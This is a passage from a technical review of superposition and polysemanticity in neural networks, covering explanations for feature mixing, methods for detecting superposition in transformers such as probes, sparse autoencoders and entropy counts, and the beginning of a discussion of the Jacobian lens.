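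*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* argues more generally that training can settle on a good but imperfect solution that happens to mix features. When features are rare, the inputs where mixing them causes errors are even rarer, and regularisation or noise in the gradients may overwhelm the small benefit of separating them. The post ranks this among the most likely alternatives to superposition, but acknowledges having no concrete demonstration of polysemanticity without superposition in a real model.

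The optimiser may also cause features to line up with particular axes of a residual stream, even though the architecture treats all axes alike. Adam, a common optimiser for language models, scales each weight's update by an estimate of the recent size of that weight's gradients. Rotating the coordinates changes these estimates and therefore the course of training, and adding width would not remove this dependence.

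*Signal in the Noise* used SAEs to find pairs of unrelated features that interfere in two small language models, Pythia-70M and GPT-2 Small. Some of the patterns appeared in both. Chance collisions should mix different pairs of features in models with different initial weights, so the overlap is evidence against chance as the only cause. But it does not favour a shortage of dimensions over the other explanations, because similar training text could give both models the same correlations.

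### Correlated data

Interference can be useful when features occur together. Suppose two features always have the same value and share one dimension, with directions of length 1/√2. The reading of the first feature is then ½f₁ + ½f₂, which equals f₁. Half of the reading is interference, but the result is correct. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference.

Researchers trained autoencoders to reproduce which of 10,000 common words appeared in Wikipedia passages. "Beatles" was too rare to get close to a full dimension of its own, and the network could hardly reconstruct it when it was the only word in the input. In real passages, related words strengthened the signal for "Beatles", and the R² for its reconstruction exceeded 0.5. Context improved the reconstruction in 81% of the validation passages that contained the word. When the related words appeared without "Beatles", a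 negative bias and the ReLU suppressed the false signal.

To see how the available width affects these arrangements, they also used artificial data with 12 features, correlated like the months so that each occurred most often with its neighbours on a circle. The results depended on width and on weight decay, a training penalty on large weights:

| Data | Condition | Arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| 12 features with circular correlations | m below 6 | Circle, with neighbours close together |
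| 12 features with circular correlations | m from 6 to 10 | Opposite pairs |
| 12 features with circular correlations | m = 12 | Perpendicular directions |
| 10,000 words | m = 200 | Distinct clusters of related words |
| 10,000 words | m = 800 | Weaker clusters |
| 10,000 words | m = 800, with weight decay | Clusters return |

Weight decay favours constructive interference because this arrangement needs smaller weights. If a network relies on the ReLU to remove interference, each represented feature needs a direction of length close to 1, so the squared lengths add up to about d. A linear network that keeps only the m directions along which the data vary most needs a total of m. With 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is about 10,000 for the ReLU network and 200 for the linear one.

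In the word models, weight decay can restore structure that a moderately wider layer had weakened. But all of these models had fewer dimensions than words, so the effect was not tested in a layer with room for every word. In the artificial data, opposite pairs had already replaced the circle at six dimensions, and the remaining overlap disappeared once there were as many dimensions as features. On this evidence, the circles and clusters need correlated data and either a tight bottleneck or a milder one combined with weight decay.

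Weight decay can make features overlap even when there is no bottleneck. A simple example is a linear autoencoder with two dimensions and two features of mean 0, variance 1 and correlation r. Without weight decay, it would reproduce both features perfectly. If the loss is the squared error plus γ times the sum of the squared weights, the best network multiplies the shared component of the features, f₁ + f₂, by 1 − γ/(2(1 + r)), and their difference, f₁ − f₂, by 1 − γ/(2(1 − r)), or by zero if that is negative. With r = 0.8 and γ = 0.2, the multipliers are about 0.94 and 0.5, and the cosine between the two feature directions is 0.31. If γ rises to 0.4, the network drops the difference and gives both features the same direction, leaving the second dimension unused.

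Overlap also faded at different widths for different groups of words. As Prieto and colleagues widened their word models, the representations of the months became nearly perpendicular to one another, while those of Roman numerals still formed an ordered pattern. Even words with an R² below 0.3 fell into sensible clusters, so a meaningful arrangement did not imply accurate storage.

An SAE used to look for features can introduce mixing of its own. According to *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026), an SAE's learned directions can become polysemantic when features often occur together, because the SAE has to limit both its reconstruction error and its rate, roughly the amount of information in its code. The features need not be positively correlated, since two independent features that are each active on 90% of inputs occur together on 81% of them. Mixing in an SAE may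 therefore result from the limit on its rate, however wide the network under study is.

### Energy costs and nonnegative activity

A penalty on activity can separate variables into different neurons even when neurons are plentiful. According to Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, Whittington and colleagues proved in 2023 that this happens in a simple network if the variables are statistically independent. *Range, not Independence, Drives Modularity in Biologically Inspired Representations* (Dorrell, Hsu and colleagues, 2024) extends that result by giving the exact condition for this separation for any dataset.

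Dorrell and colleagues use a linear autoencoder with more neurons than variables. It must reproduce every variable exactly, and its activations cannot be negative. The best solution meets these requirements with the lowest energy, which is the average squared activation plus a penalty on squared weights. They note that ReLUs and weight decay impose similar constraints in ordinary networks.

Suppose two uncorrelated variables, s₁ and s₂, each range from −1 to 1 and have mean 0. A neuron that encodes only one of them needs a bias of 1 to avoid going negative. A neuron that encodes s₁ + s₂ needs a bias b large enough to offset the lowest value of the sum. The variables contribute the same amount to the total average squared activation whether they are mixed or separate, so only the bias terms differ. These are b² for the mixed neuron and 1² + 1² = 2 for the two separate ones.

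If both variables are sometimes −1 at the same time, b is 2 and b² is 4, so separate neurons use less energy. If the sum never falls below −1, b is 1 and the mixed neuron uses less energy. The switch occurs when the lowest value of the sum is −√2, or about −1.41.

The general condition compares these costs for every possible mixture. Shift each variable to mean 0 and choose its sign so that its minimum is no further from zero than its maximum. In the best network, each neuron depends on only one variable exactly when

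(minimum of Σⱼ wⱼsⱼ)² + Σⱼ≠ₖ wⱼwₖ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ > Σⱼ (wⱼ × minimum of sⱼ)²

for every set of weights w that mixes variables. The minima are over the dataset, and ⟨sⱼsₖ⟩ is the average product of two variables. The condition does not involve the number of neurons, provided there are more neurons than variables, or the strength of the weight penalty.

Extreme values affect whether variables are represented by separate neurons much more than typical values do. Dorrell and colleagues built a dataset in which removing a single point changed the best network from one with a separate neuron for each variable to one whose neurons mix variables. If every combination of extreme values occurs, the variables separate even when they are correlated, so the range of combinations in the data predicts modularity better than statistical independence does.

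They also tested the idea in a nonlinear network that received an image with one bright pixel. The network had to report which of nine regions contained the pixel and which of nine positions it occupied within that region. When region and position were independent, the hidden neurons separated the two under the energy and nonnegativity constraints, but not without them. Removing extreme combinations, such as the lowest region number with the lowest position number, made the neurons mix the variables. The same amount of statistical dependence had less effect when all the extreme combinations were kept.

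These results are strong evidence that modules can form without a shortage of neurons. In Béna and Goodman's networks, by contrast, specialisation generally increased as neurons or connections became scarcer. The theory applies less directly to a transformer's residual stream, which can take negative values and usually has no penalty on its activity. It also requires exact reconstruction, so it does not cover networks that have to drop some features.

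### Mixing that helps later computation

A neuron may mix variables because a later step needs the combination. Suppose a readout must detect whether exactly one of two on/off variables, a and b, is active. If one neuron represents a and another represents b, no single threshold on a weighted sum of the two gives the right answer in all four cases. Adding a third neuron that computes ReLU(a + b − 1), which is 1 only when both variables are active, solves the problem, because the correct answer equals a + b minus twice the third neuron's activation. With these three neurons, a linear readout can separate the four cases into any two groups.

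Neuroscientists call a single neuron's response to several variables mixed selectivity, and *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) treats the term as their usual name for polysemanticity. Rigotti and colleagues argued in 2013 that nonlinear mixing helps the brain because it lets a simple readout make many classifications. In their recordings from monkeys performing a memory task, neural activity occupied fewer dimensions on error trials. This fits the explanation but does not show that losing the dimensions caused the errors.

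Mixing for this purpose uses extra dimensions. Ten on/off variables have 1,024 possible combinations, and a linear readout needs 1,023 dimensions to separate them into any two groups. A shortage of dimensions would make such mixing harder.

Some ways of mixing responses to several stimuli also make each stimulus much harder to recover accurately, as Orhan and Ma found in 2015. For instance, suppose one neuron carries a + b and another carries a + 0.8b, where a and b are the variables to recover and each neuron has independent noise with standard deviation σ. Subtracting the two responses and dividing by 0.2 recovers b, but with noise of about 7σ. A neuron devoted to b would have noise of only σ. If the neurons instead carried (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2, b could also be recovered with noise of σ.

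*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives an example in which the computation itself needs mixed neurons. The product of two numbers can be written as

xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4.

A small ReLU network can approximate the squares of x + y and x − y with neurons that each respond to one or the other. In the post's experiment, a network with four neurons learned roughly this solution. Someone testing x and y separately would call its neurons mixed, even though the network has four neurons for only two inputs. The neurons no longer count as mixed if the sum and the difference are treated as the features.

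Other apparently mixed neurons may respond to a single property that researchers overlooked. A neuron that fires for both a river bank and a savings bank might respond to the spelling they share, a confound that *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) examines in language models. The energy theory suggests that mixed neurons can also arise because mixing variables that never reach their extremes together can use less energy, even if no classifier uses the mixture.

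### A common format for many readers

A network can also reserve a subspace for one kind of result because this simplifies later computations. Suppose ten earlier components can each produce the same kind of result, such as a person's identity, and ten later components need to use it. If each earlier component writes its result in different directions, each later component needs ten readouts, for a total of 100. If they all write in the same directions, each later component needs only one, for a total of ten. A later component that has learned to use the result from one earlier component can then also use the same result from another.

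This explanation does not require the layer to be short of dimensions. However, a common format saves weights, so a shortage of parameters could encourage one even in a very wide layer.

A common format might also create a capacity limit. If two components write different results to the same directions at once, the components that read those directions may be unable to separate the results, and the network would have to use them one at a time or mark them differently. An experimenter who found a small subspace that holds only a few items might then conclude that a shortage of capacity had created it, when the limit was a side effect of sharing the format. The J-space in language models may be one such format.

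Simple tasks show that the requirements of a computation can determine a small subspace. Prieto and colleagues trained a network to give the compass direction from one city to another among the 1,000 most populous in the US. Each pair of cities appeared only once, so correlations between cities in the data could not explain the result. A linear probe trained on some of the cities recovered the coordinates of others with an average R² of 0.98.

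The intact network was about 98% accurate. Keeping only the subspace for the coordinates, and so discarding more than 90% of the dimensions, lowered accuracy only to 93%. Removing only that subspace lowered it to 22%. The network computed mostly in a few directions because the task needs only two numbers per city. In a similar network that added integers modulo 113, the corresponding accuracies were 100%, 94% and 3%. These experiments show that a specialised subspace can form because a task needs few numbers, but they do not test whether many separate components share one format.

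### The case that remains for capacity

Researchers who favour the capacity explanation can accept all of these mechanisms. Scherlis and colleagues mention that polysemanticity has other causes, and *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* predicts that superposition will explain a substantial share of it in practice. The best reply from researchers who favour capacity is that these mechanisms do not explain how a layer could hold more recoverable features than it has dimensions.

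The collision experiments have at least as many neurons as features, the energy theory assumes more neurons than variables, and the network that multiplies two numbers has four neurons for two inputs. Mixed neurons or modules appear in all three cases, even though a layer with perpendicular directions could store all the same variables. Shi and colleagues therefore treat having more than m recoverable features as a stronger claim than polysemanticity, one that labels on neurons cannot establish. They also propose measuring whether overlapping directions give a better reconstruction than the best perpendicular arrangement of the same width. A pair of features that share a neuron incidentally would fail this test because separate neurons would do at least as well.

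Constructive interference complicates the reply, because correlated features can inflate the count. Two features that always have the same value can both be recovered perfectly from a layer of width one, so they count as two features even though the layer stores only one number. More generally, if d correlated features vary in at most m independent directions, a linear readout can recover them all from m dimensions. A high count is therefore evidence of superposition in a useful sense only if the features can vary separately. For example, the R² for "Beatles" exceeds 0.5 in real passages but is close to zero when the related words are absent.

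Patterns in real networks are also consistent with a shortage of neurons, but they do not rule out chance. Elhage and colleagues noted that polysemantic neurons become more common in the later layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, and are very common in the early MLP layers of transformers. Their toy model predicts more sharing where features are sparser, and they expected features to be especially sparse in both places. But sparsity also makes accidental mixing more likely to survive training, because the features that share a neuron are rarely active together.

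The amount of mixing in language models is harder to explain with the simple collision model. In that model, a neuron can hold at most two features without interference, one with a positive weight and one with a negative weight. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* cites a study of a small language model in which neurons responded to 3.6 identifiable patterns on average. Some of those patterns may be related. Features from different contexts might also share a neuron safely if later layers can use the context to tell them apart. The preliminary report on incidental polysemanticity raises this last possibility, but its experiments do not test it.

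## How can superposition be detected in a transformer?

Superposition is easy to check in a toy model because researchers choose the features and can read their directions from the weights. In a trained transformer, they have to find both the features and the directions. One method may show that a feature's value can be read from the activations without showing which direction stores it, while another may find a direction that the rest of the network doesn't use.

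Shi and colleagues distinguish six claims about a feature by the evidence that each one needs:

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| Representation | Some readout predicts the feature better than a guess made without the activations |
| Accessibility | A readout of a stated kind recovers the feature to a stated accuracy |
| Identification | The estimated direction matches the feature's own direction, apart from sign and scale |
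| Functional substitution | The model behaves the same when a reconstruction replaces its activations |
| Causal use | Changing the feature changes behaviour through the proposed route |
| Mechanistic faithfulness | The explanation predicts the results of new interventions |

Claims further down the table are more ambitious, but they do not always imply the earlier ones. For example, pushing activations along a direction may change a model's behaviour even if the direction only roughly matches the feature.

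### The output head

Feature directions are most certain at the end of a language model. The output head is a matrix with one row for each token in the vocabulary, and a token's score is the inner product of its row with the final activation vector. If we treat tokens as features, we can therefore read their directions from the weights. There are often more than 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions, so these directions cannot all be orthogonal.

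In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) examined the language-model heads of four families of open models, OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia, with 70 million to 72 billion parameters. No token's row of the head's weight matrix had length zero, so they concluded that the heads represent every token and are strongly in superposition. After they scaled the rows to length 1, the average squared overlap between rows fell roughly as 1/m, where m is the model's width, although the data were too noisy for them to fit a line.

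They expected the models' loss to follow the same pattern because of results from a version of the toy model that let them control the amount of superposition. With little superposition, the loss comes mainly from dropped features, so the benefit of extra width depends on how quickly frequency falls from common features to rare ones. With strong superposition, the loss comes mainly from interference, which depends on the squared overlaps between features and so falls roughly as 1/m as the width m increases. In networks with 10,240 features, the loss was proportional to 1/m raised to the powers 1.01, 1.0 and 0.89 for three very different frequency distributions.

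Even in toy models, the pattern fails when a few features are far more frequent than the rest. Guo and colleagues found that it also fails in layers below the critical width. Token frequencies are not skewed enough to break it, because they fall roughly in proportion to 1/rank, which is within the range where Liu and colleagues found an exponent near 1.

To test the prediction, they measured the loss of the open models on four collections of text and fitted

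loss = C/mᵃ + constant.

The fit had 18 parameters, with C and a shared by all models and a separate constant for each of the 16 combinations of model family and text collection. The constants account for the part of the loss that width cannot remove, such as that caused by the unpredictability of language. The exponent a was 0.91 ± 0.04. Published results for another family, Chinchilla, implied an exponent of 0.88 ± 0.06.

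The overlap measurement adds little to this. Random directions also have an average squared overlap of 1/m, so an untrained head would show the same trend. Some overlap is unavoidable because every token has a row by design and there are more tokens than dimensions. The loss is better evidence, since it depends on how well the model can use those rows.

But the models in each family also get deeper as they get wider, and the layers before the head contribute to the loss too. Liu and colleagues argue that the exponent could still be close to 1 if designers balance width and depth so that both contributions shrink together, but they did not measure them separately. They also cite a theory, which they consider relevant mainly to networks with more parameters than necessary, in which loss falls as 1/m because a wider network averages the noise of more parameters doing the same job. An exponent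 near 1 is therefore consistent with superposition in the head but could have other causes.

The result also gives no direct evidence about inner layers, where the useful features may be grammatical roles, topics or intermediate results. The J-lens finds directions for tokens in inner layers, but it selects them by their average effect on what the model is disposed to output, so it cannot provide a full list of features either.

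### Probes for named features

Researchers can train probes on an inner layer to predict properties they know how to label. To test whether a few neurons encode a property, they can restrict its probe to a small number of neurons and measure how much the accuracy drops.

Shi and colleagues report that Gurnee and colleagues looked for superposition in the Pythia models in 2023, using more than a hundred properties. In the early layers, single neurons responded to a particular two-word phrase and to unrelated phrases, but not to other phrases that shared one of its words. For one phrase, adding the activations of three such neurons separated it almost perfectly from the other word combinations in the data.

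One would expect this if phrases share neurons in different combinations. Suppose three neurons all respond to the target phrase, and each also responds independently to 1% of other phrases. Any one neuron is then a poor detector, but only one other phrase in a million activates all three.

Gurnee and colleagues interpreted the pattern as superposition, but they did not try to show that the layer had more features than neurons. The pattern could also arise if each neuron represented only one feature, a property that the phrase shares with others, such as its topic or grammatical form. The sum would then detect a combination of these properties.

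Neurons are only one set of axes, so a more general test compares the directions of several features. Probe weights are unsuitable for this comparison because the angles between them can differ from the angles between the features. In the earlier example, two feature directions are 60 degrees apart in a plane. The linear map that separates them exactly must read each feature along a direction perpendicular to the other, so the two readout directions are 120 degrees apart. The cosine similarity is therefore 0.5 between the features but −0.5 between their probes.

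Another estimate of a feature's direction is the average activation when the feature is active minus the average when it is inactive. If features are on or off and the activation vector is a sum of their directions, this difference equals

w₁ + Σⱼ (how much more often feature j is active when feature 1 is active) wⱼ.

The difference in mean activations between texts with and without feature 1 gives the feature's direction, w₁, if the other features are equally common in both groups. But suppose feature 2, with direction w₂, is active in 60% of the texts with feature 1 and 10% of the texts without it. The estimate is then w₁ + 0.5w₂, which has a cosine of 0.45 with w₂ even if w₁ and w₂ are perpendicular. To measure overlap, researchers therefore need texts in which the features vary independently, or a method that corrects for how they occur together.

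A failed linear probe does not prove that a feature is absent, as the opposite pair in the first section showed. A linear estimate of feature 1 from h = f₁ − f₂ explains only half its variance, but with p = 0.01, counting feature 1 as active whenever h is above 1/2 finds 99% of its occurrences and produces no false alarms. Some properties need more than one cutoff. If a layer stores a number along one direction, a single cutoff can detect numbers above 5, but detecting numbers close to 5 takes two.

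A successful probe is easier to interpret than a failed one, but it also needs a comparison. Random weights can make many properties linearly readable, as they do with pairwise ANDs, so researchers should train the same probe on an untrained copy of the model. If the probe performs much better on the trained model, that suggests training made the property easier to read.

### Fitting a larger dictionary

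Probes can find only properties that someone thought to label. SAEs (sparse autoencoders) instead learn their candidate directions from unlabelled activations. An SAE first computes a strength for each direction by taking a weighted sum of the activations, adding a bias and applying a ReLU. It then multiplies each direction by its strength and adds them up to rebuild the activation vector. If x is the original vector, x̂ the rebuilt one, zᵢ the strength of direction i and λ a constant, a common training objective is to minimise

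‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ zᵢ,

with directions of length 1. The penalty on total strength encourages the SAE to use only a few directions for each input.

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs of three sizes on the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial language model. They called a direction dead if it was never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

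| Directions in the dictionary | Share that were dead | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 million | about 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4.2 million | about 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33.6 million | about 65% | 11.7 million |

All three SAEs used fewer than 300 directions per token on average and explained at least 65% of the variance of the activations. Many of the directions had clear interpretations. One responded to both text about the Golden Gate Bridge and pictures of it, although the SAE had been trained only on text.

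The researchers chose the size of each dictionary, and larger dictionaries had more live directions, so none of the three totals is a count of the model's features. Shi and colleagues note that the Gemma Scope team, which released a large public collection of SAEs, also said that finding 30 million directions would not establish that there are 30 million features.

A dictionary can have more active directions than the layer has dimensions even when there is no superposition. Suppose a layer with m dimensions stores m independent variables along perpendicular axes, and each variable can be positive or negative. The strengths in an SAE cannot be negative, so it needs two directions per variable, one for positive values and one for negative. A perfect dictionary for this layer therefore has 2m directions in opposite pairs. It looks like a dictionary for 2m features in superposition, even though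 each pair describes a single variable.

An SAE may also undercount features if it leaves up to a third of the variance unexplained, because the remainder may contain features that its dictionary missed.

### How dictionaries go wrong

The penalty can make an SAE combine features that the network stores separately. Suppose a network has one direction for words that begin with S and a perpendicular one for the word "snake". The word "snake" always activates both, so using both directions at strength 1 adds 2 to the sum in the penalty. The SAE could instead learn a single direction halfway between them, which rebuilds the same vector with a strength of √2 (about 1.41). Its direction for words that begin with S would then stay inactive for "snake", which is called absorption. This also creates false overlap, because the new direction has a cosine of 0.71 with the one for S, although the network's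 two features are perpendicular.

Splitting is a related problem, in which a larger dictionary replaces one general direction with several narrower ones. A direction for French text might become separate directions for French news, recipes and poetry. The network may or may not represent these as distinct features.

Bussmann and colleagues (2025) reduced absorption with the Matryoshka SAE, a nested design in which the first part of the dictionary must also reconstruct the activations on its own. According to Shi and colleagues, a measure of absorption for first-letter features fell from 0.49 to 0.05 in one language model, while explained variance fell by two percentage points.

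Even without a hierarchy of features, an SAE can reconstruct activations well using the wrong directions. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) generated artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with an average of 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of directions and the correct average number to activate. When all features were equally frequent, three of the four designs they tested, including Matryoshka, explained about 67% of the variance but recovered almost no features. One found only three of the 3,200 directions with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The fourth, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of directions active for each input, found 99.9%.

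With unequal frequencies, which are more realistic, all four designs explained about 71% of the variance. TopK found 43% of the features and the others found 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most frequent. The artificial layer was very crowded. It had half the number of dimensions that the rough formula for sparse optimisation given earlier gives, which is about 200. But TopK's success with equal frequencies shows that crowding alone did not make the directions impossible to find.

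Nobody knows the true features of a language model, so researchers judge SAEs by indirect scores. Korznikov and colleagues tested these scores with dictionaries that had limited room to learn. They trained SAEs on the Gemma-2-2B language model and, in one version, kept every direction within a cosine of 0.8 of its random starting point. The results were close to those of ordinary SAEs:

| Measure | Ordinary SAE | Held near its random start |
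|---|---|---|
| Explained variance | 0.85 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy of written descriptions | 0.90 | 0.87 |
| Predicting a concept from one direction | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Editing one fact and leaving others unchanged | 0.72 | 0.73 |

For the second measure, one language model described what activated a direction, and another used the description to predict which texts would activate it. A study reviewed by Shi and colleagues gives another reason for caution about such descriptions. Bolukbasi and colleagues (2021) found that the texts that most strongly activated random directions had coherent themes about as often as the texts that most strongly activated real neurons.

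A cosine of 0.8 still leaves considerable room to learn, because a direction can turn by up to 37 degrees. That is enough to reach a cosine of 0.6 with a target that was perpendicular to its starting point, whereas random directions in this 2,304-dimensional layer typically have a cosine of only about 0.02 with one another. When Korznikov and colleagues kept the directions completely fixed, explained variance fell to 0.58. The experiment therefore shows that the usual scores barely distinguish well-aligned directions from roughly aligned ones. The researchers present it as a criticism of the scores, and it does not show that SAEs learn nothing.

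The directions in a dictionary also depend on the random initialisation or the training settings, according to several studies cited by Korznikov and colleagues. If two runs on the same activations produce different dictionaries, at most one of them can be the network's own set of features. A direction that appears in both is a better candidate for one of those features, although runs can also share an error such as absorption.

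Some concepts, such as the days and months that language models represent on circles, may not correspond to single directions. Shi and colleagues report that Engels and colleagues changed models' answers to simple calendar questions by replacing activations in the planes containing these circles. An SAE can only approximate a circle with a set of separate directions. If it uses one direction at a time, eight evenly spaced directions leave at most 15% of a point's squared length unexplained, and 32 leave at most 1%. The number of directions needed therefore depends on the accuracy required, although the layer uses only two dimensions for the circle.

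### An entropy-based count

Counting every direction in an SAE's dictionary gives a rare, weak direction the same weight as a common, strong one. *Superposition as Lossy Compression* (Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues, 2025) proposed a count that depends on how much the SAE uses each direction.

They first run the SAE on many inputs and add up the strengths of each direction. Dividing each total by the sum of all the totals gives the share qᵢ of direction i. The effective number of features is the exponential of the entropy of these shares,

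exp(−Σᵢ qᵢ ln qᵢ).

This is the formula for effective rank from the forgetting experiments, with shares of strength in place of shares of singular values. Four directions therefore count as 4 if they are used equally, and as fewer if one dominates. Effective rank cannot exceed the width of the layer, but the effective number of features can, because an SAE may have many more directions than the layer has dimensions. Bereska and colleagues divide the effective number of features by the number of neurons and interpret a ratio above 1 as superposition.

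A measure of superposition based on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was tested on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons at different levels of sparsity. For each model, a reference value was calculated from the weights, and the measure's count was calculated only from an SAE trained on the activations. The two had a correlation of 0.94. This shows that the measure can rank these models by how much superposition they have, but not that its counts are accurate, because a method that always gave double the right number would have a perfect correlation.

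The count also depended on the SAE's settings. In a network with 64 hidden neurons, it levelled off as the dictionary grew if the penalty λ was at least 0.1. With λ at 0.01, it kept rising across all the dictionary sizes tested, apparently because of feature splitting. Bereska and colleagues therefore recommend using the measure to compare networks analysed in the same way, and warn against treating it as a literal count.

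The researchers also tested the measure on tasks where superposition should be difficult. When they reduced the dimensions of small transformers that reverse or sort sequences, the ratio rose to about 1 and stopped there. Further compression made the models fail. This fits the toy-model results, because these tasks probably keep most of their features active at once.

A measure of the effective number of features distinguished superposition from polysemantic neurons when applied to dropout. Dropout can mix features across neurons by encouraging redundancy, but it reduced the effective number of features by up to half. Redundant copies use neurons that could otherwise hold other features.

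In the small language model Pythia-70M, the effective number was highest in an early MLP layer, where about 21,000 SAE directions were active. The paper gives this effective number as 5,600 in the text but as 10,000, or 20 times the number of neurons, in a figure caption. Both are far above the layer's width, but this is not enough to establish superposition, because the formula uses only how active the directions are and ignores the angles between them. In the earlier example of positive and negative values, 2m directions with equal shares give a ratio of 2 even though all m variables are perpendicular.

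### Results under adversarial training

Bereska and colleagues used the measure to test a prediction by Elhage and colleagues. If interference between features makes networks vulnerable to adversarial examples (inputs altered slightly to cause errors), training on such examples should reduce superposition.

In image classifiers, adversarial training raised or lowered the effective number of features depending on the task and the size of the network. It as much as doubled the number when there were only two classes, and lowered it by up to 60% when there were ten. Among networks with one hidden layer, those with eight neurons lost features on every task, while those with 512 gained them even with ten classes. In ResNet-18, a deeper network, early layers lost up to half their effective features and late layers gained up to four times as many. These late-layer gains disappeared when the network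 was a quarter of its usual width.

Bereska and colleagues describe an abundance regime, in which a network has room to add features that help it resist attacks, and a scarcity regime, in which it has to drop some features. This is plausible because they varied width directly and found that the effect depended on it. However, they mostly compare each network's feature count with its own count before adversarial training. A wide layer could double its effective features and still have fewer features than neurons, in which case it gained features without needing superposition.

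Another indirect measure, SAE reconstruction error, suggests the opposite. Shi and colleagues report that Gorton and Lewis (2025) found lower error in more robust versions of ResNet-18 when the number of active directions was fixed, and that they interpreted this as a sign of less superposition. Reconstruction error and entropy measure different properties of an SAE, and neither directly counts recoverable features.

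### Whether the network uses a direction

A direction that researchers can interpret may still have no effect on the model's output. Templeton and colleagues therefore tested whether the concept assigned to a direction is present when that direction is active, and whether changing the direction's strength has a related effect on behaviour. They showed that both were true for a number of selected directions, which is strong evidence about those directions but little evidence about the millions of others.

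Removing a neuron can also have little effect, even if the neuron detects a feature accurately. Gurnee and colleagues found single neurons that detected French text in models of different sizes. Removing one raised the loss by 8% in a model with 70 million parameters but by only 0.2% in a model with 6.9 billion, perhaps because the larger model had other ways to represent French.

Researchers can run more thorough tests when they already understand the task. According to Shi and colleagues, Makelov and colleagues (2025) studied how GPT-2 Small completes a sentence with the name of the person receiving something. They estimated a direction for each relevant property from average activations, much as described for probes. Rebuilding activations from these directions preserved the model's behaviour, removing the directions disrupted it, and editing them had almost the same effect as swapping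 in activations from a different sentence. SAEs trained on ordinary text did worse on all three tests, although the researchers spent less effort tuning them.

A case study by Braun and colleagues (2024) shows how much the training objective can affect the number of directions a sparse autoencoder (SAE) finds. A standard SAE learned 593 directions clustered around one direction along which the activations varied a lot. An SAE trained to preserve the model's output and later activations learned only two. When the researchers replaced the activations along that direction with values from other inputs, the output hardly changed, except at the first token. The standard SAE had therefore used hundreds of directions to represent variation that barely affected the model's output.

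### The minimum evidence at one layer

To show that a layer of width m has more usable features than dimensions, researchers must list more than m specific features whose values can vary separately. This excludes duplicates, the positive and negative parts of one number, and groups of narrow features that only trace out a curve. Researchers also need inputs that break the usual correlations, such as text containing "Beatles" without its related words.

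A single readout must then recover every feature on the list to a stated accuracy on held-out inputs. The readout needs a nonlinear step, because under the m/d limit a linear readout can recover at most 51% of the variance of 1,000 uncorrelated features in 512 dimensions, the width of Pythia-70M. It should also be simple, because a powerful readout might compute a feature that the layer itself does not represent. A linear map followed by a bias and a ReLU is a reasonable choice, since a neuron in the next layer can do the same.

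If the features come from an SAE, the directions should also reappear with different random seeds and dictionary sizes, and they should recover independently labelled properties better than a dictionary kept close to its random initialisation. More than m such directions cannot all be perpendicular in an m-dimensional space, so a separate test of overlap is unnecessary.

Showing that the features are usable also requires intervening on them, which researchers can do with a random sample. Suppose a layer with 512 dimensions has 1,000 candidate features that pass the readout test, and researchers change 100 of them chosen at random. If 80 produce the predicted effect, and random directions of the same length do not, the estimated number of usable features is 800, with a 95% margin of error of about 80, which is well above the layer's 512 dimensions. Testing only the clearest features would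 not support the same estimate.

Each existing study provides part of this evidence. Gurnee and colleagues tested only a little over a hundred named properties on real text. Templeton and colleagues found millions of candidate directions but tested the effects of only a selected few. In the output head, the list of features and their directions are known, but the features are limited to tokens.

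## How can a specialised subspace be found, and how much does it hold?

Showing that a layer is in superposition requires a count of its features. Finding a specialised subspace requires evidence about what particular directions do.

Researchers first propose a set of directions, ideally using a criterion that does not depend on the computation they expect to find. They then show that the directions carry particular content by reading it from the activations, and by changing it and observing a matching change in the output. Next, they remove the directions and check that the model gets worse at some tasks but not at others of similar difficulty. They must also repeat the removal with other directions, because almost any large disturbance harms a model.

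Removing random directions is a weak comparison on its own. In a layer with 4,096 dimensions, projecting out ten random directions removes on average 10/4,096 of an activation vector's squared length, or about 0.24%. If the ten proposed directions account for 5% of the squared length, projecting them out removes about 20 times as much. A matched-norm control corrects for this by changing the activations by the same amount along other directions.

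Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic carried out most of these steps for the J-space in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked mainly with the language model Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key experiments on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. They were looking for a counterpart to the global workspace, which some neuroscientists use to explain why people can describe and reason with only a small part of what their brains process. In this theory, information becomes consciously accessible when it enters a limited store that many separate processes can read. Anthropic's summary for general readers, *A global workspace in language models* (2026), describes this as information we can report, control and use for deliberate reasoning. The researchers tested for these functions and took no position on whether the model has experiences.

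### The Jacobian lens

The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, finds one direction in each layer for every token in the model's vocabulary. Write h(ℓ, t) for the residual stream vector at layer ℓ and position t, and h(final, t′) for the vector at the end of the model at position t′, which is either the same position or a later one. A small change to the first vector causes a change in the second. The Jacobian matrix, ∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t), records how much each coordinate of the second changes for a small change in each coordinate of the first. The J-lens uses its average,

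J(ℓ) = E[∂h(final, t′)/∂h(ℓ, t)],

taken over positions t, positions t′ from t onwards, and a thousand passages of 128 tokens each. This gives one m × m matrix per layer. If W is the matrix of the output head, then each row of W·J(ℓ) is the J-lens vector for one token. Apart from a normalisation step, it is the direction at layer ℓ that most increases the token's average score, now or later in the text.

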